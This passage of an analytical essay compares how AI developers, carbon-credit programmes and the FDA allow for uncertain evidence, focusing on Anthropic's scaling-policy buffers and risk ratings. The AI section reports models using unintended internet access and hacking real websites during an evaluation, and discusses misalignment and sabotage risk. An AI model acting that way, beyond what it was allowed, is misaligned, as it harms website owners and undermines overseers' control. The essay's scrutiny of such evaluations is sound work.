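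This buffer was mainly an allowance for growth between tests. Anthropic dealt with weak elicitation separately, by widening its definition of a dangerous model. A model counted as dangerous if it could do serious harm after extra training and other improvements costing less than 1 percent of its original training cost. If training cost $100 million, evaluators had to consider what someone could do with another $1 million. An allowance for effort is easier to test than a percentage added to a score, because evaluators can spend the money and see what happens. However, spending it on one method doesn't show what another would have achieved.

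The policy also covered tests that models triggered too early. If a model triggered a test, Anthropic would analyse whether the real buffer was more than sixfold. If it was, and the model was not close to the next level, the company could write a new test and resume training. That makes sense when a test is too strict, but the policy called for this analysis only after a model had triggered a test, so an unwelcome result would get more scrutiny than a welcome one.

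In October 2024, after a year under the policy, Anthropic said that its tests in one domain "were not explicitly designed to establish the 6x scaling buffer". It couldn't predict the buffer confidently with the techniques it had, so it relied on observations and rough predictions. Some of its tests also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that neither problem posed much risk at the time.

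The buffer was hard to check because it was measured in effective compute. To confirm that a test triggers with a sixfold margin, evaluators have to predict how a model with six times the effective compute would perform before anyone has trained one. By contrast, anyone can check whether a developer added 6 points to a test score, although 6 points might still be the wrong allowance.

### When a developer can't rule out danger

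Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still used a fourfold increase in effective compute to decide when a model needed full testing, but it described the margin in words, requiring a model to be "sufficiently far below" each danger threshold. If Anthropic couldn't show this, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold and apply the stronger safeguards. The policy included some "headroom" in case someone stole or modified the model in the months after testing, but acknowledged that the effects were very difficult to estimate.

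Anthropic used an easier threshold as a margin when it assessed whether a model could automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It could rule this out by showing that the model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. This works only if the model fails the easier test. A frontier model is unlikely to fail it today, because the longest time horizons of public models are now well past eight hours.

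Treating unresolved doubt as failure puts the burden of proof on the developer and doesn't require a discount rate. It is also drastic, because the developer loses the whole result instead of a percentage of it. OpenAI accepted this kind of setback in August 2026, when it slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). But someone still has to decide how much doubt is too much. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who manages the policy, made that decision. One executive might be satisfied at 80 percent confidence and another only at 99 percent, and both could describe the model as "sufficiently" far below the threshold.

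A milder rule would require more testing whenever a result's confidence interval includes the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 30 percent and a model solves 8 out of 40 tasks. The best estimate is 20 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 8 to 32 percent, so the evaluators have to run more tasks. If the model still solves 20 percent of 160 tasks, the interval narrows to about 14 to 26 percent and the model passes. The developer has to pay for the extra tests, but that is probably a better use of its money than arguing about a discount.

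This rule has two weaknesses. If evaluators add tasks a few at a time and stop as soon as the interval clears the threshold, they will pass too many dangerous models by chance, so the rule should fix the number of extra tasks in advance. The interval also covers only sampling error, so running more tasks doesn't correct for weak elicitation.

### Strong arguments instead of a buffer

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Two weeks earlier, it had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In the new policy, Anthropic gave competition as the reason for the change, arguing that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

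Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the industry should do. For the industry, it recommends a standard of a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely, or that AI systems won't carry out sabotage that leads to it. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this standard regardless of what its competitors do, but it does promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the evidence, the safeguards, the remaining risk and whether the benefits justify that risk.

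The rules for these reports contain nothing like the sixfold buffer. Anthropic acknowledges that this flexibility is a problem because developers may disagree about what counts as a good risk assessment. It suggests that governments or other outside bodies should eventually judge the arguments. For now, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a report is adequate. The policy requires an outside review if the report covers models past the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request one.

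Version 3.4 still has numbers in some of its thresholds. One way to cross the threshold for automated research is for AI progress to run at double its earlier rate, for reasons that plausibly include automation. The doubling marks the point at which danger begins, so Anthropic would need a separate allowance for error in measuring the rate of progress. Similarly, Anthropic's policy mentions California's SB 53 as a law that defines catastrophic risk with specific thresholds, but deciding which harms count as catastrophic doesn't settle how much to allow for uncertain evidence about them.

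A company can also change the threshold. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research on 8 July 2026, a week before the cutoff date for the risks assessed in its August Risk Report, and said the new wording better matched the danger it had in mind. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), found the new wording harder to understand but acceptable. Mowshowitz was more worried about the general pattern, and expects any leading developer to change or ignore a threshold that its model crosses in a way that seems harmless. A safety margin offers little protection if the developer can move the threshold when a model gets close to it.

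### From "very low" to "low"

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers didn't intend) as "very low". In a later update on Claude Mythos Preview, it called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It didn't think these errors were dangerous at the model's level of ability, but said the same standard of rigour wouldn't be enough for more capable models. In August it raised its rating of misalignment risk to "low".

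Axios reported that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz's account of the report adds that Anthropic's uncertainty had grown, so the company chose a rating of "low" even though its individual claims supported "very low". This works like a discount, in that Anthropic disclosed its best estimate, moved it in the cautious direction and explained why. The ratings aren't numbers, so it didn't give the size of the adjustment.

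The August report breaks the risk into terms that could be expressed as numbers. For each kind of misalignment, the expected harm is the chance that it exists, times the harm it would do, times the share of that harm that nobody prevents. Anthropic gave its estimates in words. It judged that severe, undetected misalignment across a wide range of a model's behaviour was "very unlikely", and that people or safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting catastrophe. One reader might take this to mean a 1 percent chance of misalignment with 70 percent of the harm prevented, which leaves 0.3 percent of the possible harm. Another might read it as 5 percent and 55 percent, which leaves 2.25 percent. Both readings are fair, but the second gives more than seven times the risk of the first. Without numbers, nobody can tell whether a change from "very low" to "low" is that large.

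Mowshowitz agreed with the higher rating and would have chosen it even after accepting all of Anthropic's claims, but did not accept all of them. The report describes eight ways that a misaligned model could contribute to catastrophe and treats the list as sufficient. Mowshowitz objected that ruling out eight known ways provides little reassurance if the real failure happens in a way nobody listed.

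Anthropic was also less sure how capable its models were. The August report covers an unreleased model called Model 2, and Axios quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Results on the remaining measures differed. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on a general index of ability, about a month of normal progress. On a measure of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8 percent, against 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. A small margin that looked adequate on the general index could therefore fail to cover most of the change in the ability that matters for automated research.

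METR, an outside reviewer, had already examined the February report's section on automated research, with access to some non-public material. It concluded in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating for that risk, citing significant problems with the rigour of the argument and with how Anthropic interpreted some of its evidence. These criticisms don't mean that the risk was high. But because Anthropic had not stated any allowance for weaknesses in its argument, readers couldn't tell whether the criticisms should change the rating.

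Test scores don't measure some kinds of failure. Mowshowitz writes that in one evaluation, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past records. Anthropic also ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, so the number of exchanges isn't a measure of harm. Still, the filters blocked nothing in those exchanges, however well they had performed in tests. Under the EU code, the safety margin should allow for deactivated safeguards, but taking a few points off a filter's test score wouldn't make up for eleven months with the filter off. Regular checks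 that the filters were running would have helped more.

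## How carbon accounting deducts for poor measurement

Several carbon crediting programmes publish a figure or formula for the allowance that the EU code leaves to each developer. A carbon credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide, or an equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas, that a project has kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. Companies buy credits to offset their emissions, and donor governments pay for similar reductions as climate aid. Nobody can observe emissions that didn't happen, so the programme estimates what emissions would have been without the project (the baseline) and subtracts the actual emissions.

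Suppose a country used to lose 20,000 hectares of forest a year, and each hectare released 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so its baseline is 10 million tonnes a year. After hiring more rangers, it loses 18,000 hectares in a year, which releases 9 million tonnes, and it claims a reduction of 1 million tonnes. Every step of the measurement adds some error. Analysts estimate the area from satellite images, and they estimate the carbon per hectare by measuring trees in sample plots and converting the diameters and heights into weight.

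An ordinary national greenhouse gas inventory is supposed to be as likely to be too high as too low. Estimates behind carbon credits are meant to err low, because a company can use a credit to justify emitting a tonne even if the credited reduction never happened. Neeff (2021), in *What is the risk of overestimating emission reductions from forests*, traces this principle to the Marrakesh Accords of 2001, which set the rules for the Clean Development Mechanism, the Kyoto Protocol's scheme for crediting projects in developing countries. The Accords require that the scheme's methods "should be conservative in order to prevent any overestimation" of reductions. Draft UN guidance in 2008 turned this requirement into "conservativeness factors", which discount a claimed reduction according to its random error.

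Besides applying a discount, a programme can be cautious by choosing the lowest of several plausible baselines or by leaving out some of the carbon that a project probably saved. A discount has the advantage that it can shrink when the measurement improves.

### The TREES formula

The Architecture for REDD+ Transactions (ART) issues credits to governments that reduce deforestation across a whole country or large region. REDD+ is the UN's name for paying developing countries to protect their forests. Winrock International's *REDD+ Uncertainty Training* describes the deduction in version 2.0 (2021) of ART's standard, TREES.

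The country first runs a Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a random value for each uncertain input, such as the area cleared or the carbon per hectare, calculates the result, and repeats this at least 10,000 times. The middle 90 percent of the results form an interval, and H is half the width of that interval, as a percentage of the central estimate. The share of the reduction that ART withholds is:

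deduction = 0.524417 × H / 1.645006

The constants come from the normal distribution, or bell curve. The middle 90 percent of the curve extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the centre, so dividing H by 1.645006 gives the standard error. A point 0.524 standard errors below the centre has 70 percent of the curve above it, so the deduction lowers the best estimate to a one-sided 70 percent confidence bound. If the estimate has no bias, a country will receive more credits than it earned about 30 percent of the time, a risk ART has decided to allow.

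For a half-width of 30 percent, the standard error is 30/1.645, or 18.2 percent, and the deduction is 0.524 times that, or about 9.6 percent. A country that claims a reduction of 1 million tonnes gets roughly 904,000 credits.

According to Aster Global's *TREES Verification Opinion* (2023), Guyana claimed 8,934,274 tonnes for 2021 and lost 1,343,198 of them, about 15 percent, to the uncertainty deduction. Another 446,714 went into a shared reserve that ART keeps in case forests are later lost, which left 7,144,362 credits. Under the formula, a 15 percent deduction implies a half-width of about 47 percent. If the deduction had used a one-sided 95 percent bound, it would have been the whole half-width, or about 4.2 million tonnes.

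Schneider, Lauer and colleagues (2025) criticise that difference, among other things, in *Inputs to the draft ART TREES 3.0 standard*, comments from the German research institute Oeko-Institut. They point out that ART's allowable-risk factor cuts the deduction by more than two thirds and leaves little confidence that the reductions happened. They want ART to use the 90 or 95 percent level, as most other crediting programmes do. They write that the UN's crediting mechanism under Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement also requires this. Their comments concern a draft, and ART released the final standard in June 2026, according to Rainforest Foundation US's *TREES 3.0*.

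### Stepped deductions

The World Bank's Forest Carbon Partnership Facility (FCPF) and the UN-backed Green Climate Fund set deductions by bands of uncertainty instead of a formula. *Improving uncertainty in forest carbon accounting for REDD+ mitigation efforts* (Yanai, Wayson and colleagues, 2020) lists both sets. The FCPF deducts nothing for uncertainty below 15 percent, 4 percent for uncertainty between 15 and 30, 8 percent between 30 and 60, 12 percent between 60 and 100, and 15 percent above 100. The Green Climate Fund deducts nothing for uncertainty below 30 percent, 2 percent for uncertainty between 30 and 50, and 4 percent above 50.

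The table below applies all the rules to the same half-width. The last column shows the deduction that a one-sided 95 percent bound would give.

| Half-width of the 90% interval | TREES 2.0 | FCPF | Green Climate Fund | One-sided 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 20% | 6.4% | 4% | 0% | 20% |
| 40% | 12.8% | 8% | 2% | 40% |
| 80% | 25.5% | 12% | 4% | 80% |
| 135% | 43.0% | 15% | 4% | Everything |

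The banded deductions are small compared with the errors. At a half-width of 80 percent, the FCPF's 12 percent deduction gives about 60 percent confidence that the country has not received too many credits, and the Green Climate Fund's 4 percent gives about 53 percent. With no deduction, it would be 50 percent. Yanai and colleagues explain that the funds want countries to keep protecting forests even when measurement is poor, and that some of the penalties exist only to encourage better measurement. Neeff, who studied 18 countries in the FCPF's programme, proposes much larger discounts, from 9 to 44 percent.

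Bands are easy to apply but create odd incentives at the edges. Under the FCPF rule, a country with a reduction of 10 million tonnes loses 400,000 at an uncertainty of 29 percent and 800,000 at 31 percent, so it has a strong reason to dispute those two percentage points. A country that improves from 59 to 31 percent still gets the same deduction. The TREES formula instead deducts about 0.32 percent of the credits for every percentage point of half-width.

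Neeff also warns that discounting each programme separately can understate what they achieve together. Suppose 18 programmes of equal size each have a half-width of 30 percent and independent errors. The errors partly cancel, so the half-width for the total is only about 7 percent. A 70 percent bound on the total would require a deduction of 2.3 percent, but the TREES formula deducts 9.6 percent from each programme and therefore from the total. The errors would not cancel this way if every country used the same faulty equation to estimate a tree's weight, because they would no longer be independent.

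### Subtracting two uncertain numbers

A percentage deduction depends heavily on what the uncertainty is a percentage of. Take the country whose emissions fall from 10 million to 9 million tonnes, and suppose that it knows each figure to within 10 percent. The baseline is uncertain by 1 million tonnes and the actual emissions by 0.9 million. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares:

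√(1.0² + 0.9²) = 1.35 million tonnes

The reduction is only 1 million tonnes, so it is uncertain by about 135 percent. The country can't be sure that its emissions fell, even though it measured them fairly well.

If the country puts the 10 percent uncertainty of its total emissions into the TREES formula, the deduction is about 3 percent and it receives 968,000 credits. If it applies the same formula to the same data but uses the uncertainty of the reduction, the deduction is about 43 percent and it receives roughly 571,000.

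The FCPF (2020) guidelines specify that the half-width must be that of the reduction itself. The Green Climate Fund's rule was less clear, and Yanai and colleagues could not tell whether its "aggregate uncertainties" meant the uncertainty of emissions in the crediting period or of the reduction. In this example, the choice between these readings determines whether the deduction is zero or the maximum.

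An earlier version of TREES, from 2020, adjusted the two totals separately. If the uncertainty in a country's baseline exceeded 15 percent, the country lowered the baseline by the excess, and it raised its actual emissions by the same rule. With an uncertainty of 15 percent on both, the country in the example would have lost no credits. At 20 percent, its baseline would have dropped by 5 percent to 9.5 million tonnes, and its emissions would have risen by 5 percent to 9.45 million. Its reduction would have shrunk from 1 million tonnes to 50,000, and it would have lost 95 percent of its credits.

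The deduction depends as much on the size of the reduction as on the quality of the measurement. If the country had cut its emissions from 10 million to 5 million tonnes, with the same 10 percent uncertainty in each figure, the reduction would be uncertain by 22 percent and the TREES deduction would be 7 percent. A deduction based on uncertainty in the difference therefore takes the largest share from countries whose emissions have changed little, and their claimed reductions are also the most likely to be measurement error.

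But errors in the two totals are rarely independent. If analysts use the same tree equations in both periods, an error in the equations affects both totals in the same direction and partly cancels in the subtraction. Yanai and colleagues assume a correlation of 0.5 when they compare programmes. The next table shows the effect on the 1-million-tonne reduction.

| Errors in the two totals | Uncertainty of the reduction | TREES formula | FCPF | Green Climate Fund |
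|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 135% | 43% | 15% | 4% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 95% | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Fully shared | 10% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

Even a fully shared error does not cancel completely. TREES 2.0 leaves the uncertainty in tree equations out of the calculation, and the draft of version 3.0 justified this on the grounds that the error is the same in both periods. Schneider and colleagues reject this argument. If the equations overstate the carbon in every tree by 10 percent, a baseline of 10 million tonnes is calculated as 11 million, and actual emissions of 9 million tonnes as 9.9 million. The calculated reduction is then 1.1 million tonnes instead of 1 million, which is still 10 percent too high.

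Countries can estimate changes in forest carbon more precisely by measuring the same plots again, because error shared by both surveys partly cancels. Yanai and colleagues compared carbon in 1,093 Minnesota forest plots in 2003 and 2018. The uncertainty in the change was 1.5 tonnes of carbon per hectare when they treated the two surveys as independent samples, and 0.8 when they compared each plot with itself. Few of the countries eligible for REDD+ payments had surveyed permanent plots more than once by 2020, partly because of the cost. Some had relied on satellite positioning to find their plots again and failed to locate them.

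Studies of whether an AI model helps people do something dangerous also measure a difference. Suppose 100 novices attempt a laboratory planning task with a model's help and 30 succeed, while 20 out of another 100 succeed without it. At 90 percent confidence, the two success rates are uncertain by plus or minus 7.5 and 6.6 percentage points. But the difference between them is only 10 points, and it is uncertain by plus or minus 10 points, or 100 percent of its value.

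The safety case would claim that the model adds little, so the cautious adjustment is upward. A one-sided 70 percent bound, like the one in TREES, would raise the estimate from 10 points to about 13, and a 95 percent bound would raise it to about 20. This allowance is better stated in points, because a percentage would not work for a model that added nothing, just as it does not work for a failure rate of zero.

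Researchers could reduce the uncertainty by testing the same people with and without the model, much as foresters remeasure the same plots. But people learn from their first attempt, so the researchers would have to vary the order or use different tasks that are equally hard.

### Does a deduction improve measurement?

In principle, a deduction rewards countries for measuring better. Suppose a country cuts emissions by 10 million tonnes and narrows the half-width of its estimate from 28 to 14 percent. Under the TREES formula, it gains about 446,000 credits, worth $4.5 million at $10 each, which would pay for a good deal of fieldwork. Under the FCPF bands, it gains 400,000 credits. Under the Green Climate Fund's rules, it gains none, because it already had no deduction.

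TREES also lets countries recover deducted credits. At the end of a crediting period of several years, a country can recalculate the deduction for its total emission reductions. If the earlier deductions add up to more than the new one, the country gets the difference back. Winrock International presents this as a reward for investing in better methods. An AI regulator could do something similar by restoring part of a discount when later evidence confirms a developer's earlier result.

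However, a country can get the same increase in credits at no cost by leaving sources of error out of its calculation. Yanai and colleagues examined 60 baseline submissions to the UN and 18 programme documents sent to the FCPF. They found that countries commonly underestimated their uncertainty and that very few combined the separate errors correctly.

Some countries greatly understated their uncertainty. One 2019 report to the FCPF estimated net emissions at 0.8 million tonnes a year, and the middle 90 percent of its simulations ran from −3.3 million to 5.6 million. The country should have reported this range, which is 8.9 million tonnes wide, but it reported 0.11 million, the uncertainty in the median of 10,000 simulations. A country can make that figure as small as it likes by running more simulations. At least five countries made this mistake, and some reported uncertainties as low as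 0.1 percent. An AI developer would make much the same mistake if it reran one small set of prompts thousands of times and counted every run as independent evidence.

Another country reported an uncertainty of 1.5 percent after combining 18 forest types whose individual uncertainties averaged 19 percent. The arithmetic was right for sampling error, which partly cancels across forest types, but the country left out the errors that all the types shared. With this method, a country can lower its reported uncertainty by dividing its forests into more types. If it assigns an independent error of 10 percent to each type, two equal types give a combined uncertainty of 7 percent and twenty give 2.2 percent, with no new measurements. One country dropped a third of its plots because they contained very large trees.

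Yanai and colleagues write that countries may have reported low uncertainties in response to the payment rules, or because they were confused about how to calculate uncertainty. Many of the mistakes are easy to make honestly. The effect on the credits is the same either way. The UN's reviewers often accepted implausibly small uncertainties without comment.

Schneider and colleagues are more suspicious of the wide freedom that the draft of TREES 3.0 gave countries to choose their data and models. Citing earlier research on carbon projects, they write that participants with this kind of freedom often pick the values that earn them the most credits. A deduction calculated afterwards does not correct this, because each favourable value can have a reasonable confidence interval.

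Reporting uncertainty more fully can also cost a country money at first. Winrock International cites a 2024 review in which 91 percent of countries reported the uncertainty in their forest areas, but only 4 to 14 percent reported it for carbon per hectare and tree equations. A country that adds the missing sources will usually see its interval widen and its deduction grow. The FCPF limits this penalty by capping the deduction at 15 percent. But a low cap also makes it easier for countries to afford not to measure, and Neeff notes that some chose not to report one type of uncertainty and accepted the maximum discount instead.

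In 2014, when countries first submitted baselines to the UN, they could leave out uncertainty altogether. Since then, more of them have included it and used better methods. Deductions were in place over this period, but donors also paid for training and technical help, and the programmes made uncertainty estimates compulsory. Nobody has compared similar countries with and without a deduction, so it's unclear how much of the improvement the deductions caused. Yanai and colleagues also cite work suggesting that more intensive monitoring can cost more than the extra credits are worth.

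A deduction seems to need an auditor who checks the uncertainty as carefully as the result. In April 2026 the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, which sets quality criteria for credits, set several conditions when it approved TREES 2.0 credits for carbon removed by growing forests (ICVCM, 2026). One is that outside verifiers must assess whether a country's sampling was demonstrably conservative, or else accurate with every potential source of uncertainty captured. For AI evaluations, the equivalent would be an outside reviewer who checks how many of the developer's trials were really independent and which errors its uncertainty interval leaves out.

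### Inflated baselines

Measuring a forest honestly and completely still does not show what would have happened to it without the project. TREES assumes that emissions would have continued at their average over a past five-year period. Schneider and colleagues call this assumption the largest source of uncertainty in the method, and the deduction does not account for it. In a preliminary analysis of past deforestation, they found that a five-year average often predicts the next five years poorly, because deforestation also depends on crop prices, road building and the weather.

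These errors don't cancel across countries, even when some baselines are too high and others too low, because countries with inflated baselines sell more credits. Suppose two countries each have a baseline of 10 million tonnes and neither does anything to protect its forests. Emissions drop to 9 million in one because beef prices fall, and rise to 11 million in the other because a new road opens. The baseline errors average zero, yet the first country can claim a million credits, while the second gets none and doesn't have to cancel anyone else's. With a half-width of 30 percent, the TREES deduction would remove 96,000 of the million false credits.

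The draft of TREES 3.0 made this selection worse by letting a country choose a start date up to four years before it applied. A country could look at its past emissions, then join and claim credits if they had fallen or stay out if they had risen. AI developers would have a similar advantage if they could run several evaluations and then choose which to include in a safety case.

Guyana's credits came from a special rule for places with a lot of forest and little deforestation. The rule allows a baseline above past emissions, on the theory that clearing would otherwise increase. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2024 study of 310 such places, in which deforestation was below its historical level in 43 percent of them. That doesn't show that Guyana's baseline was wrong. But the 15 percent deduction covered errors in measurement, so it would have been the same even if the forests had never been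 under threat.

Schneider and colleagues recommend a separate deduction for the baseline, based on how badly past averages have predicted later emissions. They suggest a 95 percent confidence level, which they say the Article 6.4 mechanism already requires when a baseline relies on historical emissions. Suppose that in one case in twenty, emissions fell at least 25 percent below the previous average for reasons unrelated to any project. The country in the example would have to lower its baseline from 10 million tonnes to 7.5 million. It would then get no credits for cutting emissions to 9 million tonnes, and 3.5 million credits for cutting them to 4 million. This deduction is severe, but it quantifies a systematic error by comparing old predictions with what happened. AI developers could do the same when they set their margins under the EU code.

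*Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to measure how far baselines were inflated. The researchers studied 26 projects in six countries, mostly local projects selling offsets to companies, whereas TREES covers whole countries and regions. For each project, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of unprotected areas whose deforestation had closely followed that of the project site before the project began. They used later deforestation in this mix to estimate what would have happened at the site without the project.

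Most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. The developers of the 18 projects with enough published information had expected up to 89 million credits by 2020. West and colleagues estimated that only 5.4 million of these, about 6 percent, corresponded to real reductions.

The result depends on how well the comparison areas match the projects. Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) replied in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* that many of the matches were poor and that the global satellite data were unsuitable for measuring deforestation at these sites. If the comparison areas faced less pressure from farmers and loggers than the project sites did, the method would make successful projects look ineffective. These are serious objections to the 6 percent figure, but even if the true share were five times as high, only 30 percent of the credits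 would be real. Removing the rest would take a 70 percent discount, and the largest deduction in the FCPF's bands is 15 percent.

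## How drug regulators allow for uncertain evidence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines for sale, also publishes numerical allowances for uncertainty. These cover more kinds of error than the carbon deductions do, including the chance that results from animals or old trials won't hold for the patients who will take the drug. The allowances are recommendations in guidance documents, so a company can use another method that meets the legal requirements.

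### A limit on the upper bound

Companies can win approval for a type 2 diabetes drug by showing that it lowers blood sugar. But cardiovascular disease is the leading cause of death among people with diabetes, and a drug could lower blood sugar while harming the heart. In the 2000s an analysis suggested that rosiglitazone, a widely prescribed diabetes drug, raised the risk of heart attacks. Krentz and Hompesch's *Cardiovascular Safety of New Drugs for Diabetes* calls the FDA's experience with rosiglitazone the main reason for the rule that followed.

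Under the FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), companies had to compare the rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths on the new drug with the rate in a control group. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the risk ratio, so a ratio of 1.3 means 30 percent more events on the new drug. What happened next depended on the upper end of the ratio's 95 percent confidence interval:

- At 1.8 or above, the company needed more data before it applied for approval, if necessary from a large safety trial.
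- Between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug if its benefits outweighed its risks, but the company generally had to run another trial afterwards to get the upper end below 1.3.
- Below 1.3, the company generally didn't need another heart trial.

The 1.8 limit let the FDA approve a useful drug on about a fifth of the evidence it eventually wanted. With two groups of equal size and d events in total, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is about 2/√d. If both groups show the same event rate, the upper end of the interval is e^(3.92/√d), which falls below 1.8 at 45 events and below 1.3 at 224. Because a harmless drug can look harmful by chance, it needs about 122 events to have a 90 percent chance of meeting the 1.8 limit, and 611 for the 1.3 limit. If 2 percent of patients have an event each year, the company must follow about 6,100 patients for a year to meet the higher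 limit and about 30,600 to meet the lower one.

The 1.8 limit allowed for sparse early data, but it didn't mean that the FDA would tolerate an 80 percent increase in heart attacks. Suppose a large trial estimates the ratio at 1.5, and the upper end of the confidence interval is just under 1.8. Because these intervals are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the lower end is about 1.25. The drug meets the limit, even though the trial is strong evidence that the drug raises the risk by at least a quarter. The FDA warned that such a result would not be reassuring and told companies to consider the best estimate and the whole interval as well as the upper end.

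A confidence interval also gives no information about patients the trial left out. The FDA dealt with this separately by telling companies to include older people and people with advanced diabetes or kidney problems, and to run trials for longer than the usual three to six months.

Companies had to do a lot of testing. Smith, Goldfine and Hiatt (2016), in *Evaluating the cardiovascular safety of new medications for type 2 diabetes*, counted 17 large trials, finished or under way, with more than 140,000 participants. According to the FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), no completed trial had found an increase in ischaemic events (those caused by a blocked blood supply), and some had found a reduction. RAPS, a society for people who work in medical regulation, reported that the FDA later approved Jardiance and Victoza for reducing the risk of cardiovascular death.

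The rule may still have been necessary despite these results. Companies may have abandoned drugs that looked risky in early trials because they expected those drugs to fail the later ones, and without the large trials it would have taken longer to find the benefits. But the rule imposed the same burden on drugs that had shown no sign of harm. At a meeting in October 2018, the FDA's outside advisers said that requirements for trials after approval should depend on warning signs in a drug's own data, "rather than a one-size-fits-all approach".

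In March 2020 the FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance and issued a draft that sets a minimum amount of evidence. Under the draft, companies should collect at least 4,000 patient-years of data on the new drug in late-stage trials, with at least 1,500 patients taking it for a year and 500 for two years. The patients should include at least 600 with cardiovascular disease, 600 over 65 and 500 with moderate to severe kidney disease. If 2 percent of patients have an event each year and the control group is the same size, 4,000 patient-years on the drug would give about 160 events across both groups. The upper end of the interval for a harmless drug would typically be about 1.36, so the new minimum doesn't guarantee enough data to meet the old 1.3 limit. The FDA can ask for more data if a drug's early trials raise a concern.

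### Relying on an older drug's effect

When an effective drug for a deadly illness already exists, it is usually unethical to give some patients a placebo. A company testing a new drug compares it with the existing one instead, which is called a non-inferiority trial. If the two drugs perform about equally, the new one probably works, but only if the existing drug was working in that trial. The company can't confirm this without a placebo group, so it has to rely on earlier trials.

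The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) explains how to calculate the largest acceptable gap between a new drug and an old one. Suppose earlier trials found that patients on placebo had 1.7 times as many strokes as patients on the old drug, with a 95 percent interval from 1.4 to about 2.1. The company uses the cautious end of that interval, 1.4. The FDA calls this M1, the whole effect that the company can safely assume the old drug has.

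Showing that the new drug has lost less than all of that effect would prove only that it beats a placebo. Patients who could have taken the old drug need more than that, so the FDA and the company choose a smaller margin, M2, which is the largest loss that would be clinically acceptable. If the new drug must keep half the effect, the calculation is:

M2 = e^(½ × ln 1.4) = e^0.168 = 1.18

The company uses logarithms because ratios multiply. A drug exactly at this margin causes 1.18 times as many strokes as the old drug, and a placebo would cause 1.18 times as many as that drug, or about 1.4 times as many as the old one. For the new drug to pass, the upper end of the 95 percent interval for the ratio of strokes on the new drug to strokes on the old one must be below 1.18.

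The FDA gives the example of a company that compared ximelagatran with warfarin, an older drug that prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. Six trials from 1989 to 1993 suggested that patients without warfarin had about 2.8 times as many strokes and related events. The low end of the confidence interval was 1.898, and requiring ximelagatran to keep half of that effect gave a margin of 1.378. In the new trial, patients on ximelagatran had 1.39 times as many events as patients on warfarin, with an interval from 0.91 to 2.12. The upper end was above even 1.898, so the trial didn't show that ximelagatran was better than no treatment. The drug might have been slightly better than warfarin, but the company had to show that it wasn't unacceptably worse.

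This method allows for sampling error in the earlier trials by using the cautious end of their confidence interval, and for sampling error in the new trial by using the upper end of its interval. The choice of one half is a decision about how much benefit patients can acceptably lose. The FDA would still need to make that decision if it knew the old drug's effect exactly.

None of these steps directly addresses the possibility that the old drug no longer works as well as it did. Doctors may now prescribe other medicines alongside it, or treat healthier patients. The FDA calls the assumption that the effect has stayed the same the "constancy assumption", and describes the uncertainty about it as "largely unquantifiable". A company may have to reduce M1 further to allow for this uncertainty. The FDA advises against automatic discounts, though it acknowledges that it is tempting to "take half".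 It wants the company to state a specific concern and use whatever data exist. For instance, if the old drug worked less well in women and the new trial includes more women, the company can calculate a smaller effect for that mix of patients.

Choosing a more stable measure of a drug's effect can also reduce the problem. Suppose an old trial found that 80 percent of patients on placebo had a bad outcome, compared with 60 percent on the drug, a difference of 20 points. Care then improves, and the rates fall to 20 and 15 percent. The drug still prevents a quarter of bad outcomes, but the difference is now 5 points. A company that kept the old margin of 20 points could appear to show that a useless new drug works, because even a placebo would be only 5 points worse than the old drug. The FDA reports that relative effects have usually been more stable than absolute ones in trials of heart drugs.

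The recommended method also adds a little caution because it checks two separate 95 percent intervals, which is equivalent to adding the standard errors from the old and new trials. The usual way to combine independent errors, taking the square root of the sum of their squares, gives a smaller total. In the ximelagatran case, adding gives a combined standard error of 0.293 instead of 0.229. The FDA describes the extra caution as a possible allowance for small changes in the old drug's effect, although nobody calculated it from data on how much such effects change.

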